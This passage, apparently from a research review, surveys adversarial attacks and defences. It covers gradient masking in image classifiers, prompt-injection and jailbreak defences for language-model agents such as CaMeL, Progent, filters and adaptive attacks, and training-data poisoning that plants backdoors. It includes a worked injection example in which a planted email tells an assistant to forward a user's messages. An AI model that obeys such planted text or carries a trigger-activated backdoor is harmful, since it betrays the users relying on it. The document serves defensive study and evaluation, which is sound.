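| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 55% | 37% |

Even respectable-looking figures can be misleading. Mixup inference, which blends each picture with others before classifying it, added almost nothing to the 42.5% that the underlying network already scored without blending.

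The largest audit, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), used AutoAttack to re-test more than 50 models from 35 papers. Only 13 lost more than ten percentage points. The rest probably lost less because many networks in the sample were adversarially trained. A fixed set of attacks can also miss weaknesses. AutoAttack covered four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr's team examined, and it only partly succeeded on two that the team's own attacks broke completely.

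### How a defence can hide its weaknesses

Many of these defences relied on gradient masking, and a classifier with a single pixel is enough to show how it works.

Suppose the loss equals the pixel's value x, between 0 and 1, and the model gives a wrong answer once the loss reaches 0.5. The slope is 1 everywhere, which tells an attacker that raising x raises the loss. An attacker who starts at x = 0.48 and can change x by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, can therefore raise it to 0.51 and make the model answer wrongly.

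Now suppose the defender rounds the loss down to the nearest tenth:

L(x) = ⌊10x⌋ / 10

The rounding turns the graph into a staircase. At 0.48 the loss is 0.4 and the slope is zero, as it is everywhere except at the edges of the steps, where it is undefined. Projected gradient descent moves a pixel according to the sign of the slope, so this pixel stays at 0.48 however many rounds the attack runs, and the tester records the model as robust. But at the next edge, only 0.02 away at 0.50, the model is as wrong as it was before the rounding.

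An attacker can get past the staircase without using its slope, by comparing the loss at two inputs. The loss is 0.4 at x = 0.45 and 0.5 at x = 0.51, so it rises with x. Another way is to run the real model but calculate the slope as if the rounding weren't there. Athalye's team turned this into a general technique, backward pass differentiable approximation, which replaces a part like the rounding with a smooth stand-in when calculating gradients.

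Thermometer encoding, one of the nine ICLR defences, is a step function. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the code 1111110000, and every other value between 0.6 and 0.7 gets the same code. k-winners-take-all produces a rougher step function. Each layer of the network keeps only its strongest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs survive and make the loss jump. Its inventors designed it to make gradients useless. Tramèr's team smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradients at 20,000 random points around the picture at every step of the attack.

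Masking can also make adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding, k-winners-take-all and ME-Net, each combined with adversarial training, were all less robust than adversarial training alone. The likely reason is that masked gradients weakened the attack used in training, as they did the attack used in testing, so the network was trained on weak examples.

Randomness also makes gradients unreliable, because a gradient computed from one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. Attackers deal with this by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. When a defence runs a network many times in a row, the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow out of control as the attacker computes it back through all the runs.

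### Checks that expose a weak test

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients are misleading the tester:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a repeated one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change.
- Random changes within the budget fool the model where the gradient attack failed.
- A much larger budget brings no more successes.

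These checks are easy to run, but people can misread them. The paper that proposed the error-correcting codes defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where no ten-class model should beat 10%. It cited the decline in accuracy as evidence against masking, but the defence's code applied a numerically unstable chain of exponentials and logarithms that spoiled the gradients. Removing that chain was the main step in reducing accuracy from the 57% in the table to under 5%.

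Tramèr and colleagues add another warning sign, which they saw with Mixup inference. If an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence, it probably isn't adapted to the right thing.

Athalye's team also recommends practices that would make audits easier. A paper should state its exact claim, including the attacker's budget and knowledge, and come with code and trained weights. The final adaptive attack should come after the last change to the defence. Testers should also count a picture as a failure if any of the attacks fools the model on it, as AutoAttack does. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the pictures, the robust accuracy is zero, but reporting either attack alone would give 50%.

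A checklist cannot guarantee a good test of a defence. Croce and Hein found inadequate evaluations even in papers that had tried to follow published guidelines. Tramèr's team argues that for any known attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so surviving a list of old attacks is little evidence that a defence is strong.

### Cleaning pictures with an image generator

The most prominent recent case is DiffPure, from 2022. It adds noise to an incoming picture, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too, and passes the result to a classifier. The process is random and runs a large network many times in a row, so it combines two of the problems above. *DiffAttack* (2023) explains that AutoAttack fails against such defences because of these two problems and the large amount of memory needed to calculate the full gradient.

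The original DiffPure paper reported a robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) questioned whether the original test had calculated gradients in the best way, and measured 51.13% with its own method. *ADBM* (2024) used full gradients, more steps and more averaging, and measured 45.83% on 512 random test images. Each more careful test found a weaker defence, though the second drop is less certain than the first because a sample of 512 has a margin of error of about four points.

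Later attacks did more damage. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that earlier tests had used faulty gradients and too few random draws. Once they corrected both, the robustness of diffusion purifiers collapsed, even when the system took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. A second group independently reached the same conclusion. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy for two standard purifiers under one of Kassis's attacks. That attack makes smooth, natural-looking changes that can exceed the usual limit on each pixel, so the result isn't directly comparable with DiffPure's 71.29%, though real attackers needn't keep to that limit either. *TARO* also reports that its own new purifier holds up much better, but the DiffPure paper made a similar claim about its purifier in 2022.

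Testing these defences properly is slow. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested about 16 pictures a day on an A100, a powerful data-centre graphics card. At that rate, a test on 10,000 pictures would take one card about 20 months, while an attacker who needs to get only one picture through would wait about an hour and a half. The slowness therefore does far more to shield the defence from thorough testing than to protect its users.

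Athalye's team says that a defence isn't more robust just because attacks on it take ten times as long to compute. This rule is sensible for judging robust accuracy but too strict for deployed products. Even for those, an hour and a half of rented computing is only a small obstacle to an attacker.

### AI agents as auditors

Few experts can audit defences, so *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do the work. It contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers, plus 24 defences that a self-study course had rewritten as clean exercises. The agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, which it must alter within the budget. It breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered pictures falls below half of the accuracy on the originals.

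In the first round of tests, most failures came before the agents had begun to attack the defence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did best on the real code, got 31 of the 51 implementations to accept an image and return an answer in the required form. It obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version lacked. No agent produced a working attack on Max-Mahalanobis training either, although Tramèr's team had reduced that defence's accuracy to below 0.5% in 2020.

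The final version of the paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results. The strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as Opus 4 on the exercises but less than half as well on the real defences, so exercises are a poor guide to how well an agent can attack researchers' actual code.

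The agents can't reach 100%, because some of the 51 defences are sound. For example, a network trained with TRADES has a clean accuracy of 85.4%, and the best agent in the first round reduced its accuracy only to 57.2%. Adversarially trained networks of this kind have also resisted human experts.

The benchmark's public results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 2026 models would very likely do better. *Claudini* (2026) supports this expectation. In it, AI agents devised attacks on language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing methods. If agents become reliable at this, inventors could cheaply have every new defence attacked before publication, as a run in the first round cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

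### Which defences auditors pick, and which held up

Auditors choose their targets, so a long list of broken defences could mean that they pick easy ones. The ICLR audit best avoids this problem because it covered every accepted paper that made a particular kind of claim. Seven of the nine defences failed. Tramèr's team chose thirteen peer-reviewed defences to illustrate different ideas, but it settled the list in advance and reported all the results. The team had expected at least one of the defences, asymmetrical adversarial training, to survive.

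These samples are small compared with the literature. When Carlini and colleagues built their benchmark, an automated search found 1,652 papers that seemed to propose defences. By their count, later work had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Nobody knows how the rest would do, and many would be hard to test. The team narrowed the list to 211 distinct defences with public code, but could get the code from only 46 papers to run. Most of the failures were due to outdated software and missing instructions.

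An unbroken defence may therefore be one that nobody has seriously attacked. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) notes that no published adaptive attack has broken DiffuseDef or MaskPure, which apply DiffPure's idea to text. Given what happened to the image versions, the absence of a successful attack is weak evidence that these defences work. Researchers also get little credit for attacking a single defence, since they usually regard a break as publishable only if it reveals a flaw that many defences share.

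Adversarial training as Madry and colleagues proposed it held up most clearly. Athalye's team couldn't lower its claimed robustness and measured 47% on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack later gave a slightly lower figure of about 44%. The claimed robustness of a variant called cascade adversarial training also held up, but it was only 16%, at half the usual perturbation budget. Asymmetrical adversarial training retained about two-thirds of its claimed 55%, which made it less robust than ordinary adversarial training. Certified defences are a separate case because no attack within the budget can refute a correct proof.

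Defences that survived renewed attacks still need checking. Talluri cites 2025 work that found TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings, so a network's score depends on how its developer ran the method as well as on the method.

The broken defences probably did little direct harm. Tramèr's team believed that no deployed system relied on any of the thirteen. A company that had adopted one because of its published score would have used more computation, and often lost accuracy on unaltered images, for little or no protection.

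## Experiments on defences for language models

Like image defences, most defences for language models did well against fixed attacks and failed once researchers designed attacks for them. The main exception is a family of designs that limit what an agent can do with untrusted text, whether or not the model follows an attacker's instructions. These designs have held up well against prompt injection, though they often make the agent much less useful.

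The other kinds of defence are added instructions, training against known attacks, and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. All of these can target both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Limits on the model's actions do much less against jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user and the harm usually comes from the reply itself.

### One booking email

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to find her hotel's booking email, add the stay to her calendar and send the dates to her colleague Ben. An attacker has planted a sentence in the email telling the assistant to forward Ana's recent messages to an outside address. Without a defence, the model reads Ana's request and the email as one stream of text and may carry out both sets of instructions. If it does, Ana still gets her calendar entry and may never notice that her messages were forwarded.

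Some defences add instructions to the text that the model receives. Spotlighting puts markers around the email and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats Ana's request after the email, so that hers is the last instruction the model reads. In both cases, the model still sees the planted sentence and has to ignore it. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, automatically searches for extra wording that makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests.

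Long before the email arrives, the developer trains the model by generating attacks and adjusting its weights until it stops obeying them. StruQ and Meta SecAlign do this for prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers does it for jailbreaks. Ana's assistant would read the unaltered email, and its training might lead it to treat the planted sentence as part of the email's contents rather than as an instruction.

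A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that checks the email before the assistant reads it. PIGuard, PromptGuard and a detector from the company Protect AI are small classifiers that score text for signs of an injection. The software can then delete the suspicious sentence or stop the task. DataFilter uses a language model to remove the injected instruction from the email. A filter can also check what the assistant is about to send.

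Some detectors look for the effect of an injection instead of its wording. Suppose Ana asks her assistant about an email, and it tries to forward her messages. MELON runs the assistant again on the same email, replacing her request with a harmless request for a summary. If the assistant still tries to forward her messages, the instruction probably came from the email. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the email's text, and treats failure to repeat the key as a sign that the model followed instructions in the email.

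System designs use software outside the model to control whether the forwarding can happen, in case the model follows the planted sentence anyway. CaMeL and Progent do this in quite different ways.

### How CaMeL and Progent limit an agent

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, splits the assistant in two. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, trace this part of the design to a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison. A privileged model sees Ana's request but never the email, and writes a short program:

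1. Find the hotel's booking email.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the arrival and departure dates.
3. Create a calendar event with those dates.
4. Send the dates to Ben.

The quarantined model reads the email but cannot use tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and stores the quarantined model's answer as a value, which the privileged model never receives. The program has no forwarding step, and the email's contents cannot add one.

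The attacker can still change the values. If Ana had asked the assistant to pay the deposit to the account named in the email, a false account number would send her money to the attacker even though the program ran as written. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy and allows or refuses the call. A policy that refused payments to any account number taken from an email would also refuse Ana's genuine deposit.

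These checks happen while the program is running, so a long task can fail near the end. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines the whole program before any tool runs and prompts the model to repair it if some path would break a rule.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single assistant and puts a checkpoint between it and its tools. A language model turns Ana's request into rules, which might let the assistant search her email only for the hotel's address, create any calendar event, and send email only to Ben. The checkpoint blocks any call the rules don't allow. If the assistant tries to forward Ana's messages to someone other than Ben, the call fails and the assistant continues with the task.

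Rules written in advance can be too narrow. The hotel might reasonably ask guests to reply with their arrival time, which would require a new permission for the assistant. But the hotel's request and the attacker's both arrive in the email, so the attacker could fool a model that updates the rules into allowing the wrong one. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions, to check whether the proposed rules allow anything that the old ones didn't. If they don't, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise somebody has to approve it, or a preset rule determines whether it takes effect.

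Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo's simulated office, bank and travel tasks, using the benchmark's own attacks. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 2.5% with the initial rules alone, to 1.0% even when every expansion of the rules was approved automatically, and to zero with human review. Only 6% of rule updates needed approval. On the ASB benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tool calls whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones.

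*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that Progent checks only tool calls. A planted sentence could still make the assistant falsely tell Ana that the hotel has cancelled her booking. Progent's guarantee also depends on the rules being right.

CaMeL's separation of planning from reading can fail when the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL with such requests. With the security policies switched off, the privileged model twice wrote a program that would run whichever tool the file named, and the attacks succeeded. In one category of attack, 138 of 141 injections succeeded without the policies. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

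Several protected agents can also be less safe together than each is alone. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which one CaMeL agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. The coordinator passed a summary of the database to the messaging agent as part of its instructions. Text that the other two agents had treated as untrusted therefore reached the messaging agent as a trusted request, and it sent job applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the fix, so the benchmark's ordinary attacks seldom exploited the flaw.

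### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had attacked 12 published defences from every family except system designs. They used methods based on the model's gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search guided by a language model, and human attackers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

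Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and elsewhere, gave their attackers generous conditions. They considered attackers with access to the model's full internals, to its outputs with numerical scores, or to its outputs alone. The gradient attack, which they used only on RPO, requires the internals. The automated search had access to filters' confidence scores, and the reinforcement learning attacker received a description of each defence. All the automated attackers had large amounts of computing power. The researchers tested whether each defence could be broken and explicitly did not consider how hard it was to break.

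They still recorded how many attempts the search needed. The table gives their AgentDojo results for defences added to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for Meta SecAlign alongside Llama 3.3 70B, the model SecAlign is based on. The fixed attack comes with the benchmark. The last column gives the median number of attempts before the first success, excluding cases where the search never succeeded.

| Model and defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median attempts |
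|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| with Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| with prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| with PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| with Protect AI's detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| with Google's Model Armor filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| with PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| with MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
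| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Added instructions made almost no difference to the adaptive search, but training and filters increased the number of attempts it needed. The PIGuard filter raised the median from 13 to 46, and SecAlign's training raised it from 14 to 37. These defences made the models somewhat harder to attack, but 46 attempts is very few for an automated attacker unless the service detects them and closes the account.

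The choice of model mattered as much as most of the defences. The search succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases, with a median of 58 attempts. Nasr and colleagues expected more attempts to break the model too.

The other defences did no better. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and they bypassed Data Sentinel every time. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it, so keeping the design secret gave too little protection to rely on.

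More than 500 people took part in the human test, a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know which challenges included a defence. Between them, they succeeded in all 29 scenarios that the competition shared with the automated search. The search succeeded in 69% of these, and the best participant who tried them all succeeded in 75%.

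Individual submissions usually failed. On one MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it, a rate that might lead an impatient attacker to give up. Defences didn't always lower the success rate. With GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, it rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%, and on a PromptGuard challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The PromptGuard filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so differences in who tried each challenge, and how hard they tried, probably affected these rates a good deal.

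Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. In these designs, the agent makes its plan before reading anything untrusted, so planted text can't change the plan. The study's results are therefore strong evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise an attack, but little evidence about system designs such as CaMeL.

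AI agents now devise stronger attack algorithms than the published ones, and *Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least be tested against such agents.

### AutoDojo and the weaker attacker

An attacker with access to a filter's scores and a large computing budget may be unrealistic for many products. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumed a much weaker attacker, who can place text where an agent will read it and gets only a few rounds of feedback, each showing only whether the attack worked. The attacker doesn't know which defence is in use, what the user asked for or how the model works inside. Ma, Li and colleagues tested ten defences, this time including system designs, on five models.

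The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the models at resisting attacks. It also shows the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.4-mini completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack succeeds | AutoDojo succeeds | Tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 77.2% |
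| Reminder | Added instructions | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% | 80.7% |
| Spotlighting | Added instructions | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% | 70.2% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% | 84.2% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% | 71.9% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% | 50.9% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | System design | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
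| Progent | System design | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% | 73.7% |
| ROPE | System design | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% | 66.7% |
| CaMeL | System design | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 52.6% |

PIGuard blocked the fixed attack completely but let through 28% of the adapted attacks. Among the system designs, attack success rose most against DRIFT, which plans an agent's actions in advance but also uses a language model to judge instructions as they arrive. ROPE, which Ma and several of the same colleagues designed, tracks where sensitive values came from and blocks those that trace back to untrusted text. Neither ROPE nor CaMeL relies on recognising malicious wording, so rephrasing the injection doesn't help the attacker. AutoDojo succeeded against CaMeL in at most 1.8% of cases on any of the five models.

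Some AutoDojo rates are lower than those for the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written injections. A real attacker could use either the fixed attack or a new injection, whichever worked better. The Progent and DRIFT rates may also be too low, since the researchers developed their attacks against versions with a cheaper supporting model before testing them on the real configuration.

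In Nasr and colleagues' experiment, the search defeated PIGuard in 71% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas AutoDojo succeeded in 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models and tasks were different, but much of the gap probably comes from the search's larger budget and fuller feedback. More feedback doesn't always help, though. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, its success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker rewrote its injections mainly to get past the filter, and they became worse at influencing the agent.

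An attack's success also depends on how much the user leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks into those where the user specifies everything, those where the agent has to find a detail such as a payment amount, and those where the agent has to follow instructions in a document. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases of the first kind and 54.2% of the third. The latter figure covers only 24 cases from four tasks, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. An agent that expects to find its instructions in a document can be misled by false content that doesn't look like a command, and an injection filter has little to detect in such content. Ana's request is of the second kind, because she names the actions and the recipient but leaves the dates to the email.

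Newer models can resist the fixed attack without a defence. The attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so a developer who tested a new filter only on that model would see an excellent score even if the filter did nothing. AutoDojo raised the rate to 1.8%. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026.

### The cost in lost usefulness

Adding defensive instructions has little effect on how many tasks a model completes. In AutoDojo, the reminder changed task completion rates by less than four percentage points for every model, but 40% of the attacks on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded. Spotlighting sometimes reduced task completion more. Llama 3.3 completed 57% of Nasr and colleagues' tasks without it and 39% with it.

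Training a model to resist attacks costs the developer money, but it can leave the model's performance largely intact. Meta SecAlign completed 73% of tasks on one benchmark, against 57% for the Llama model it came from. Only someone who can change a model's weights can use this defence, which usually excludes customers of closed services.

Filters tend either to stop few attacks or to make the agent less useful. In AutoDojo, PromptGuard hardly reduced usefulness, but it also hardly reduced attack success on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard and Protect AI's detector lowered the share of tasks completed by between 19 and 44 percentage points, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. MELON also has to run the model twice, which adds delay and expense.

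*PromptArmor*, a defence that asks a language model to clean the incoming text, may offer a better balance between security and usefulness. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly built AgentDojo cases. Attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases with no defence and 7.5% with either PromptArmor or a small classifier, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with the classifier. With CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 2.5% of cases and the agent completed 27.5% of its tasks. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so small differences mean little. The new cases also weren't adapted to each defence, so PromptArmor could do worse against an attacker who adapts.

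Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) gives the original result as 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed, against 84% for an undefended system. In AutoDojo, which left out the office tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by 25 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. The privileged model has to plan the whole task in code without seeing the data, and weaker models often can't. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their multi-agent version tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest for the strongest. But the biggest loss in AutoDojo was on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which completed the most tasks without a defence. General ability evidently isn't enough to prevent a large loss, and CaMeL's division of work may suit some models better than others.

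Progent reduced task completion by much less in the same tests, between 4 and 11 points. But on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence, 43.3% with ROPE and only 6.7% with Progent. Ma and colleagues didn't test CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive hand-written policies for each setting, and they cite earlier tests in which it completed no tasks.

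A company whose agent has a narrow, predictable job can therefore get strong protection from a system design with acceptable trade-offs. A general assistant that has to work out its next step from whatever it reads is harder to protect this way. An agent that rarely finishes any task will also rarely finish the attacker's, so a low attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of ordinary tasks the agent completes.

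### Whether the field is making progress

In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that research on attacking and defending language models isn't making any progress. They say that even the simplified image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that the problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of the four researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had led the audits of image defences.

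A jailbreak succeeds if the model's reply is harmful, but harm has no formal definition, unlike a wrong label on an image, and judges may disagree about it. Attackers also have no perturbation budget limiting how much they can change the input, and those who have the weights can retrain the model. Researchers therefore struggle to agree on which attacks should count, since some, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text the user has just supplied, reveal little.

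The worst attack is harder to find for language models than for image models because gradients are less useful for text than for pixels, and the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. People therefore still found better attacks on language models than software did, although software was better at attacking image models. Defenders also have no basis for methods such as certified training without a clear limit on how much an attacker can change the input.

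To evaluate defences, researchers often use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. This judge makes mistakes, and attackers can fool it too. A defence that filters replies with a similar model can get an almost perfect score because both models miss the same harmful replies. Usefulness is also harder to measure, because a chatbot has no single test set and companies change their models without announcing it.

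The argument is strongest for jailbreaks. In prompt injection, ordinary code can sometimes check whether an attack succeeded, as in AgentDojo. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's goal is often clear in prompt injection, but say that realistic test environments are expensive to build and that attackers can still phrase an injection in unlimited ways. Their list of existing defences covers training, detectors and random changes to the input, but no design like CaMeL. The omission matters because CaMeL's protection follows from explicitly separating trusted and untrusted text, which is the sort of principled basis they say there is little hope of finding.

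Rando and colleagues also discuss several objections to their position. One is that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. They agree that showing a serious weakness in a real system is worthwhile even if nobody can define the harm precisely. But they doubt that a field unable to solve carefully limited problems will solve open-ended ones, and they want each paper to state whether it aims to improve security or scientific understanding.

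A chatbot can reveal the same dangerous knowledge in many forms, including replies to a series of questions that each seem harmless. This is a problem for the view, held by some researchers, that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, while an image classifier has to recognise guacamole in some pictures and not in others. Methods for detecting signs of bad behaviour inside the model also resemble the image detectors that later attacks defeated.

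Another reply is that several imperfect layers of defence may be enough. Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have clearly protected users, but object that outsiders can't properly test safeguards that are complicated and secret. This is a fair complaint about the evidence, but it doesn't show that the layers fail to slow attackers down or make them use more resources.

People also point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues say this may well be true on average, but most models still produce harmful material under a good enough attack, and rare failures matter more as models become more capable. The results above support both points. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every injection in AutoDojo, while the competition's participants eventually broke every scenario on which the automated search was also run. "Not making any progress" is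 therefore too strong if progress includes making successful attacks rarer or more difficult.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), which focuses on what to change. They want some research to study small problems with clear answers. For example, researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use a slur, which software can detect far more reliably than "harm". They could also train a model to reveal a secret key only after a particular hidden input. They would then know that a successful attack exists, so any failure to find one would be due to the attack algorithm.

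That would replace the unlimited-budget check used for image attacks. Attacks on language models already have no limit on the input and still often fail without much human effort, so a failed attack could mean either that the model is robust or that the test is weak. Schwinn and colleagues also ask academics to favour open models, shared leaderboards and reproducible methods over breaking the newest commercial system.

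They acknowledge that simple problems could distract from real ones. People have found easy ways, missed by automated attacks, to rephrase harmful requests. Real products also combine a model with filters and account monitoring, which a small test leaves out. They also note that language may give defenders an advantage, because a filter can examine the meaning of a request or reply, while an image classifier's output is only a label.

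Schwinn and colleagues expected few outside audits of language model defences because computing was expensive and automated attacks were weak. Nasr and colleagues published one later the same year, but they had help from three of the leading AI companies. AutoDojo now gives smaller teams a cheaper way to run adaptive tests in which code can check whether an attack succeeded. Some of its target models belong to companies that can change or withdraw them, so later researchers may not be able to repeat every result.

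## Experiments on poisoned training data, model copying and privacy leaks

A prompt filter can do little about a model that learned to misbehave during training. It also won't flag a long run of harmless questions, even if someone is using the answers to copy the model or recover its training data. Of the defences against these attacks, those for privacy can offer a proven guarantee, limits on copying have mostly just made it harder, and almost every defence against poisoning has failed against some attack.

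### Backdoors from about 250 documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by adding training examples that pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with unwanted behaviour. Ordinary tests rarely reveal the backdoor, because the model behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger, which the testers don't know.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the training data, as researchers used to assume. This would make large models safer, since even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and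 then several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words), to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. When the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

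Souly and colleagues used a fairly harmless backdoor that produces gibberish, and they didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous backdoor that makes an agent issue a malicious command. They poisoned 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. With the most effective design, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of test prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. With a rarer kind of trigger, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. Poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on general benchmarks.

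The attack still sometimes worked when the poison was only 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models were also easier to poison. So there is little reason to expect size to protect the biggest commercial models, though the models Souly's and Hu's teams trained from scratch on poisoned data were much smaller.

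### When clean data makes poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that adding clean data to a fixed amount of poison can help the attacker. They told a model always to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for other users or no named user, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned another name.

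They explain this with a simple regression. Let a be how much the task (writing number lists) contributes to speaking German, and b how much the name Michael contributes. Every poisoned example has both features, so training only requires that

a + b = 1

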